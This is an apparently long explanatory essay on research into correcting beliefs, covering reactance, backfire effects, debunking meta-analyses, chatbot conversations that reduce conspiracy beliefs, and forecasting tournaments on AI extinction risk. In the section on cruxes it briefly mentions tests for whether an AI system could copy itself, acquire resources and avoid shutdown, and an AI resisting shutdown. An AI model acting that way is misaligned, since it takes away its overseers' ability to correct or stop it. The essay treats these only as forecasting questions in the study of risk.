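Studies disagree about whether climate messages cause reactance. In 2019 Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported that telling people about the scientific consensus increased reactance among Republicans and independents who doubted climate change, which in turn reduced their support for climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in a large national sample and disputed it in *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019). In 2021 Chinn and Hart again found more reactance, mainly among Republicans.

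As Rode and colleagues point out, these studies left open whether the messages did any harm overall. A message could annoy a reader and still persuade her a little. Rode and colleagues pooled 20 samples, with 19,200 American participants, that compared consensus messages with a control condition. The messages moved attitudes by 0.09 standard deviations in the intended direction. The estimate was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. The interval for conservatives ran from −0.003 to 0.13, so the messages may have had no effect on them, but there was no sign that the messages pushed their attitudes the other way. Other kinds of climate message had an effect of 0.08 on conservatives, which suggests that consensus messages are not unusually provocative.

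About half of these results concerned whether the climate is changing or whether humans are the cause, so they are better evidence about beliefs than the health experiments. But with only 20 samples, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference between liberals and conservatives. Also, a consensus message reports what scientists think, which is much milder than telling readers they are wrong.

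### "Your view of the future is wrong"

None of this evidence tests how people react to being told their forecasts are wrong. The health messages told people what to do, the Duke students learned which side they had to defend, and the climate messages reported scientists' views. Telling people "you are wrong about AI" could plausibly provoke reactance, but we can only guess how much.

Reactance to a forecast could be stronger than reactance to a factual correction. People may feel more entitled to their own judgement about an open question than about last year's crime figures. Schumpe and Leander cite research in which people reacted more strongly just before a restriction came into force than afterwards. This is only an analogy, but a settled fact may resemble a restriction already in force, which leaves little to fight over, while people can still defend their freedom to judge an open forecast.

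Reactance may also be weaker here, because it should increase with the importance of the freedom being threatened. Hong Kong Baptist University reports that Li and Shi found more reactance to messages about repeated habits. A smoker exercises his freedom to smoke many times a day, but the listener may never have estimated the chance of losing control of AI until her friend asked. She might give up her 2% estimate without feeling that she had lost anything.

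The health evidence applies more directly if the friend adds a demand, such as "You have to support a ban." Like a health message, this tells the listener what to do, and she can respond by refusing. She might refuse even if his argument had raised her estimate of the risk.

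## Does correcting a false belief make it stronger?

A listener who is annoyed at being corrected may ignore the correction. A worse outcome is a backfire effect, in which the correction leaves her more convinced of the false belief than she would otherwise have been. A few experiments on American students in 2005 and 2006 made the idea famous. Later researchers tested many more people and rarely found the effect, although they did find that corrections often leave part of a false belief in place.

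### Weapons in Iraq

The US government justified invading Iraq in 2003 partly by claiming that the country had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators found no stockpiles, but many Americans went on believing in them. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler tried to correct this belief in an experiment reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the Midwest a mock news report of a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described a CIA report concluding that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor a programme to make such weapons. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Iraq had had both the weapons and the programme, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before US troops arrived.

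Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives thought of arguments against the unwelcome correction and so came up with more reasons to believe in the weapons. Researchers now call this a worldview backfire effect, because people are defending a belief that fits their worldview.

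The 32-point difference is based on only 33 people. If about half of them read the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 64 points. The formal test was stronger because it used the full five-point scale and all 130 students. It showed that the correction's effect depended on ideology (p < .01).

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also seemed to backfire. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who did not see the correction believed the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. Another correction addressed the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, which the researchers expected liberals to believe. It worked on centrists and conservatives but had no detectable effect on liberals.

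They also repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggest that conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, or that the new wording left less room for objections. To test the first explanation, they looked at students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were right of centre. *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, a review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), counts the result for this group as a backfire effect, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

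### Fifty-two issues

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) report the largest attempt to reproduce the effect. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, correcting politicians' misleading claims on 52 issues. They chose divisive issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired.

According to Poynter (2016), an earlier draft covering 36 issues and 8,100 people had reported one exception, a correction about weapons in Iraq that backfired. A simpler version of that correction did not backfire.

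Ideology still made some difference to how well corrections worked. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, the corrections did not detectably weaken or strengthen the false beliefs.

Other researchers got similar results. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backlash against unwelcome evidence in three survey experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample. In both experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, people believed false claims less after reading an explanation than before. Nyhan and Reifler themselves worked with Wood and Porter on the experiment about Donald Trump's crime claims, in which his supporters moved towards the FBI figures. In *uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*,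 Nyhan (2024) refers readers to a later article in which, judging by its title, he argues that the backfire effect does not explain why political misperceptions last.

These experiments compare averages, so they don't rule out that corrections backfire on a few people. But someone deciding whether to correct a friend has little reason to expect the correction to backfire.

### Does repeating a myth spread it?

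Another proposed kind of backfire comes from familiarity rather than politics. People tend to believe a statement more after hearing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A correction usually has to repeat the claim it denies, so someone who reads that apricot seeds do not cure cancer might later remember only that apricot seeds have something to do with curing cancer. A familiarity backfire effect would occur if this made her more likely to believe the claim than if she had never read the correction.

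Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer trace the idea to an unpublished study in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine had less favourable attitudes to vaccination than people who had not seen it. Other researchers could not replicate the result. In 2017 Pluviano and colleagues reported a backfire from a similar comparison of vaccine myths and facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a replication of that study that used several questions for each outcome instead of one and added a group who saw only the myths, labelled as myths. This group should have been especially prone to the effect because they had little correct information to remember. The researchers measured beliefs immediately and a week later, and could not reproduce the backfire.

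The risk might be greater when people have never heard the false claim, because the correction introduces it to them. In the first experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had read only the fact-checks showed a small backfire effect a week later. The effect generally did not replicate in the later experiments.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested the same risk with invented news reports. In one, a football club left its star player out of an important match. Some readers were told that the reason was not a failed drug test, a claim they had not seen before. Across three experiments with 1,156 people, such corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, the researchers chose stories in which readers would distrust the correction. These readers did rely on the denied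 claim more when they answered questions in their own words, but not when they used rating scales. Distrust is therefore the best current candidate for a cause of backfire, though the evidence is mixed.

Someone correcting a myth doesn't need to avoid mentioning it. The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the myth. It also cites experiments in which stating the myth just before correcting it helped, perhaps because readers noticed the contradiction.

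### How noise can look like backfire

People don't always answer the same question the same way. Someone who is unsure may choose 5 out of 10 today and 7 next week without having learned anything. This random variation can look like backfire.

Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they believe a false claim, correct it, and ask again. The correction lowers everyone's belief by exactly 1 point, but answers also vary randomly, which gives the change between the two answers a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone will score higher after the correction if this variation adds more than 1 point, or half a standard deviation. If the variation follows a bell curve, this happens to about 31% of people. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the correction had backfired on almost a third of the participants. A control group that received no correction would reveal the mistake, because about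 half of the people in it would also score higher the second time.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) compared people who read corrections of false claims with people who did not. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. One claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. About half the people read corrections after their first ratings. In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose by at least 2 points in 12.65% of cases among people who had read corrections and 24.03% among those who had not. Increases were also more common without corrections in the second experiment.

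No claim backfired reliably in either experiment. Among people who had read the corrections, the share whose belief increased ranged from under 5% to over 30%, depending on the claim. This share was highest for claims with low test-retest reliability, meaning that people in the control group gave inconsistent answers about them. The correlation between reliability and the share was −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second. Belief was no more likely to increase for claims that people considered important or believed strongly, although the worldview explanation predicts that it would be.

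Low reliability can mean that a question is badly worded or that people have no settled opinion. Our listener may never have thought about whether AI researchers worry about losing control of AI. If she gives a higher answer after a correction than before, she may just have been guessing both times.

Noise can also mislead researchers who compare separate groups, as Nyhan and Reifler did. Small groups can differ by chance even after random assignment, and checking many subgroups makes it more likely that a researcher will find a difference. If a correction had no effect, testing it in 20 independent subgroups would still give about a 40% chance of at least one significant result in the wrong direction. According to the 2020 review, almost all reported worldview backfire effects come from subgroups, and the subgroups differ from study to study. Backfire effects also appeared in 37% of the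 results that relied on a single question, compared with 8% of those that used several. Averaging several answers cancels out some of the noise.

### What a correction leaves behind

A correction can succeed and still leave people relying on the false information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and usually study it with news reports like the one about the football player. Readers first learn that the club dropped him over a failed drug test, and later that the drug test was not the reason. Researchers then ask them questions such as why his season had been up and down. Readers who remember the correction may still mention drugs.

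There are two main explanations for why people keep relying on a false claim after it is corrected. One is that people want a complete account of why something happened. The correction removes the cause without offering another, so they keep using the old one. The other is that people store both the claim and its correction in memory. The claim is familiar, so it comes to mind automatically, but remembering that it was false takes effort.

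If the first explanation is right, giving people another cause should help. If the club says the player has a knee injury, readers no longer need the drug test to explain his absence. In a 2023 review that Chan and Albarracín quote in the dispute described below, Bode and colleagues also conclude that corrections work better when they offer an alternative explanation instead of a simple denial.

Suppose a colleague has told the listener that the office AI assistant deleted a client's files. The IT department says the assistant didn't delete them, and she accepts this. She may still hesitate to use the assistant, because she has no other explanation for the missing files. IT can give her one by adding that a backup disk failed. That explanation must be true, because an invented one would replace one false belief with another.

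The effect of a correction may also fade as people forget it. But in both 2022 experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who had read corrections still believed the claims much less after three weeks than the control group had at the start (d of about 1.2). Most of these claims probably mattered less to people than their politics, so corrections of political beliefs may not last as well.

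### How well do corrections work in science?

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of 75 studies on false claims about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. Their main estimate was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues object in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result comes from averaging two different effects.

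A complete experiment on corrections has three groups. One hears neither the false claim nor the correction, another hears only the claim, and the third hears both. Comparing the people who heard only the claim with those who heard both shows how far the correction reduced belief, which Chan and Albarracín call the correction effect. Comparing those who heard both with those who heard neither shows how much of the false belief remains, which they call the persistence effect. To get the 0.11, they gave persistence effects a negative sign and averaged them with the correction effects.

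For example, suppose belief in a claim averages 3 out of 10 among people who heard neither the claim nor the correction, and 6 among people who heard only the claim. The table shows the result for different levels of belief after the correction, in points on this scale rather than the standard deviations used in the meta-analysis.

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Average, with persistence negative |
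|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A combined result of zero therefore means the correction removed half of the false claim's effect. A result below zero can still mean the correction helped, as in the second row, where it lowered belief by a full point. Chan and Albarracín call negative values backfiring, which is not the usual sense of the term.

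Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their method in a reply to Butler and colleagues. They say they were asking whether corrections eliminate a misconception, not whether they reduce it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining the two let them use more of the evidence. They also found signs that researchers leave unpublished some results in which corrections failed and some in which false beliefs largely disappeared. The combined results looked more balanced, but these two biases push the combined average in opposite directions, so they could be partly hiding each other.

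The reply also gives the effect of correction on its own, d = 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50). At that size, about 61% of the time a random person who received a correction would believe the claim less than a random person who did not. The true effect could be smaller if failures went unpublished. Still, this is the relevant figure for deciding whether to correct a false claim about science, and correcting it helps. The 0.11 is relevant to whether a correction will undo the damage completely, which it often won't.

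### Stories and chatbots as correctors

If stories reduce counterarguing, a correction told as a story might meet less resistance. Ullrich Ecker, Lucy Butler and Anne Hamby tested this in 2020. They wrote corrections as stories and as plain explanations, with about the same information in each, for false claims in invented news reports, common real-world myths and controversial real-world claims. In three experiments, the stories worked no better than the plain explanations, even on controversial claims, where lower resistance should have helped most. This was true whether the researchers tested people immediately or two days later.

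The most striking evidence for direct correction comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In the original experiments, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. An AI model then argued against those reasons over several exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The effect sizes in the two experiments, d = 0.79 and 1.15, are unusually large for a correction.

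The experiment by Boissin and colleagues found no detectable difference between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an expert, which counts against the idea that people might simply trust a machine more than a person. Among the 955 participants, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

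Part of those reductions could be regression to the mean. Boissin and colleagues kept only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher before the conversation. Some of them had probably given an unusually high answer that day and would have given a lower one the second time anyway. This can make a correction look more effective than it was, and it can also produce an apparent backfire among people who start with unusually low answers. All the participants had a conversation meant to change their minds, so there was no control group to show how much their ratings would have dropped without it.

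*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) added such a control group, whose members talked to an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Its two experiments, with 2,193 people in total, changed one feature of the original conversations at a time to see which mattered. Many of these features could have affected how pressured people felt. In one condition, participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. In another, the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. Other participants received much shorter replies, or one tailored message instead of a conversation. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect.

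The conversations became much less effective only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, although it still said the theory was false. Telling it to inform people instead of persuading them worked about as well as the original instruction. Conversations with more factual argument also changed beliefs more, while building rapport and telling stories did not seem to explain the effect.

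The groups in the first of these experiments were too small to reliably detect anything less than a halving of the effect, so a warning or a debate format might still weaken it somewhat. The participants had also volunteered for an online study and agreed to describe their beliefs to an AI, so people who would refuse to do that might react differently.

Later studies suggest that the source matters after all. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite people seeing them as AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Good evidence may persuade people when it comes from many different sources, but less so when they suspect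 the source of taking sides.

### When direct correction works

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW) advises people not to hold back from correcting misinformation for fear of backfire, and the later evidence supports this advice. The conspiracy experiments are the best guide to what a correction should contain, because they used beliefs that are hard to change and tested the parts of a correction separately. They suggest finding out why someone holds the belief and then answering those reasons with evidence.

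Suppose the listener believes that no AI researcher takes losing control of AI seriously. If her friend only tells her that this is a myth, he is doing roughly what the AI did when it had to argue without facts. He should first ask where she got the idea. If she read an interview with a researcher who laughed at the risk, he can agree that some researchers do, and then show her the 2023 survey in which the median estimate was 5%. This corrects her belief and explains how she got it. If she thinks he only quotes sources that agree with him, he can let her look up the survey herself. She may still keep her own estimate at 2%, since the survey only corrects her belief about researchers.

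## What happens when the disputed belief is a forecast?

No record can correct the listener's 2%, so the friend can only offer evidence and arguments, and the listener has to decide how much to change her estimate. Psychologists have studied how people revise forecasts about their own lives. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has had well-informed people argue for months about whether AI will cause human extinction.

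### Good news and bad news

Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan introduced the standard task in 2011. Participants estimate their chance of suffering a misfortune, such as cancer or card fraud, and then learn how often it happens to people in similar circumstances. After going through a list of such events, they estimate their chances again. *The effect of induced optimism on the optimistic update bias*, a Japanese study, used the task with 40 events whose probabilities ranged from 10% to 70%. Researchers class the average risk as good news if it is lower than the participant's first estimate and as bad news if it is higher.

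Sharot and her colleagues found that people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news. For example, on learning that the average risk of a bad event is 30%, someone who had estimated their own risk at 40% might lower it to 32%, while someone who had estimated 20% might raise it only to 24%. According to *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population*, people who keep updating this way will end up too optimistic. If the same holds for forecasts about AI, listeners will accept a reassuring argument more readily than an equally good alarming one.

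Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, object that the pattern is a statistical artefact that could appear even if people treated good and bad news alike. One difficulty is that a person's own risk can differ from the average for good reasons. Suppose a woman in a well-guarded building thinks that 40% of households suffer a burglary at some point and puts her own risk at 25%. She then learns that the true average is 30%. She should lower her own estimate, to about 18% if she still thinks the building halves her odds. But her first estimate of 25% was below 30%, so the 30% counts as bad news in these studies. She seems to have become more optimistic after bad news, although her reasoning was sound.

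People at unusually high risk can produce the opposite error. But when a misfortune is uncommon, a few such people can raise the average so that most people are below it. More of the errors then make people look unresponsive to bad news. With rare good events, the same errors should make people look pessimistic. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* calls this the objection's crucial prediction and notes that Shah and colleagues reported finding such pessimism. They also analysed five experiments with several methods, all of which they considered imperfect, and found no evidence that people favour good news.

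Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied with three tests in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They report that people favoured good news about positive events as well as negative ones, which contradicts the prediction, and they call their critics' methods flawed. The dispute then moved to neutral events. In 2022 Burton and colleagues reported that people updated their beliefs unevenly even about these, which optimism could not explain. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports that this result did not replicate.

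The two sides have not settled the matter. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) still models the preference for good news as an established finding. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* instead compares people's revisions with an ideal reasoner's and finds that people commonly revise too little. That result may matter more to the friend than the dispute about optimism. Even in Sharot's account, people respond to bad news, though less than to good news. But all these experiments gave people a reliable average to compare themselves with, which the friend can't give the listener.

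### Four months of argument

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested people who had no such average. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years away.

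Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams within their own group, and finally exchanged arguments with the other group. In the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. Because they could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they also tested a substitute, paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

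The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The organisers say in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), also concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

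Fatigue may explain some of this. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled that the exchange between experts and superforecasters came after months of work, when posting in the forum was no longer required. Feedback could take more than a week, and one participant had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it arrived. Others blamed the written format or thought team identities had made people stubborn. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants may have barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them among so many other questions.

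The numbers may also be less reliable than they seem. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when asked for a percentage. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would affect superforecasters and experts less, since they are more used to probabilities or had already considered the question. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect seen in the public could be larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts.

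### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and one subject. They recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of the concerned group.

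In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists, including one from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

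Sceptics and a concerned group forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The other side's arguments explain little of even this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they had done so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the sceptics, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing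 error.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the lists mostly matched what the other side would have said. However, the sceptics' summary left out a concerned participant's argument that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics had argued the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Which of these views someone starts from affects who has to prove what, so the two sides may have understood each other's individual claims better than each other's starting points.

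### Why one surprise would not settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change the participants' forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

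Probability theory partly explains why the figure is so small. If C is the event in the crux and E is an existential catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's present estimate is an average of what she would think in each case:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives C a 20% chance. Her estimate will rise to 3.37% if C happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. The weighted average of these is 1%, her current estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because otherwise her estimate should already be higher. By the same rule, the listener who puts the risk at 2% can expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 20%. If she tells the friend she doubts that anything will change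 her mind much, she may simply be consistent.

The groups disagreed less about AI itself than their forecasts suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances (30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned) to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, such as the loss of half the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

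Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they gave more weight to arguments with several steps.

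One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity could also explain it.

### When the forecasts came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the answers with the 2022 forecasts. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome that occurred.

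| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, giving the olympiad result nearly four times the probability. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favor the experts by odds of nearly four to one, based on this result alone. The other three results also favor the experts, but they shouldn't all count as separate evidence, because the same general advance in AI could have produced all four.

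Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The average individual in either group was also no more accurate than a forecast that nothing would change. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they estimated the long-term risks to be.

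These results can't show whether the forecasters changed their minds about extinction, because they had stopped revising their tournament forecasts in October 2022. To find out, the institute would need to ask them the same question again now that they know the results.

How far the superforecasters should have changed their minds depends on why their forecasts were low. One who thought extinction unlikely because AI would develop slowly has lost much of the basis for his forecast. One who already expected very capable AI by 2100, but thought people would keep it under control, has lost less. He should probably still raise his estimate somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare and he has learned that he is poor at judging how fast AI develops.

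### Were the forecasters stubborn?

Karger and colleagues suspect that many of the tournament's forecasters were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. If participants had weighed the evidence carefully, four months of discussion should have brought them closer together. Nobody risks being embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The researchers point out that people who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how much others worried.

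The first of these findings is weaker evidence of bias than the second, because someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would also expect ordinary progress in the next few years and disaster later. The explanation also has to account for the superforecasters, who were just as hard to persuade.

The collaboration already has the data for a better test. In 2023, its participants recorded what they would think about the risk in 2100 if particular events happened by 2030. Suppose a sceptic said that a certain finding would raise his estimate from 1% to 3%. If the finding arrives and he stays at 1%, but can't name anything else he has learned, he is probably being stubborn. The question must be precise, though. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a concerned person who reads "an AI resists being shut down" may picture it defying a government, while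 a sceptic pictures an incident that only technically counts.

A forecast may also change little because of where it started. An argument that triples the odds of catastrophe moves one person from 25% to 50% but another from 0.1% to only 0.3%, although both have given it the same weight. Starting points don't fully explain the small changes in the collaboration, however. Measured in odds, the sceptics' median rose by only about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so neither side gave the other's case much weight.

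If people's forecasts differ because of their background assumptions, the forecasts should converge when everyone accepts the same assumptions for the sake of argument. Researchers could ask both sides to suppose that an AI system far more capable than humans exists in 2050, then that its goals conflict with human survival, then that governments respond slowly. The step at which the forecasts converge would show which assumption had divided them. *Why They Disagree* takes a similar approach to debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorting the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral views. Either method would locate the disagreement without showing which side is right, and people can also resist changing their assumptions.

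However, the forecasters may have kept their views because the arguments weren't good enough. A reader argued this in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. He wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it is wrong too. He added that the sceptics had little to lose by admitting a risk of 2 or 3%, while people who work on AI safety would like to believe that their work is among the most important in history. Another reader had pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who can say it has never happened before.

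The superforecasters' unchanged estimates do count against the arguments, but less than they might seem to. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years, mostly in geopolitics, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. They also did worse than the experts on AI progress, the part of the dispute where outcomes are known. A reader of the tournament's announcement noted that some groups with outstanding results in other forecasting contests put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, although he admitted that he had only a handful of examples.

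To judge the arguments themselves, researchers need to know whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years. The institute lists this as an open question. The sceptics were right to give the concerned group's arguments little weight if such people do worse on many subjects, but should have moved further towards that group's view if they do better, particularly on AI. Most of the collaboration's questions resolve by 2030, but 22 participants are too few for more than a rough answer.

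## Do frightening accounts of the future make people turn away?

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration agreed to spend weeks on the case for concern about AI, but other people can stop listening. If the friend says that AI could kill everyone, the listener may change the subject or decide that something so horrible can't be true. Some people who work on climate change or AI therefore advise against talking about the worst outcomes. Psychologists have been testing frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly on health and safety, and the results don't support a general rule against using them.

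### Fear usually persuades a little

A fear appeal tries to frighten people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of such messages, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. A random person who received it would be more persuaded than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

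Some of that effect may come from information rather than fear. When a study allowed more than one comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message with no message, so the frightened group had also received information that the other group had not. In the 21 samples that allowed them to compare a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, the difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Making an already frightening message more frightening seems to add little, though 21 samples are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

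Most of the messages concerned topics such as smoking, driving, HIV and cancer. Only 13 samples were about the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.02 to 0.45). The review also didn't cover beliefs about how likely the harm was. A smoker can resolve to quit without changing his estimate of the risk, so we can't infer much from these results about whether fear would change the listener's 2%.

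### A threat and something to do about it

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is the most influential account of when frightening messages fail to persuade. In this model, a person who encounters such a message first considers how bad the harm would be and whether it could happen to her. If she isn't worried, she ignores the message. If she is, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

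If both answers are yes, she tries to control the danger, for instance by booking a cancer test. If either is no, she can still control her fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. The model therefore predicts that a threat leads to action when it is paired with efficacy and to denial otherwise.

The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second. Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one had an average effect of 0.21. If a threat without efficacy usually led people to reject the advice, the second effect should be negative, but its interval runs from 0.13 to 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that leaving out efficacy weakens a fear appeal but does not make it backfire.

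Effects in single studies vary much more than the averages. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella, messages low in efficacy had no effect (−0.01) and messages high in efficacy had a large one (0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. A study by Smalec and Klingle found effects of −0.60 for low-efficacy messages and 1.40 for high-efficacy ones, but with only 22 people in each comparison. Tannenbaum and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, that found some negative effects. An average above zero doesn't rule out denial in some people, because larger positive effects in others may have outweighed it.

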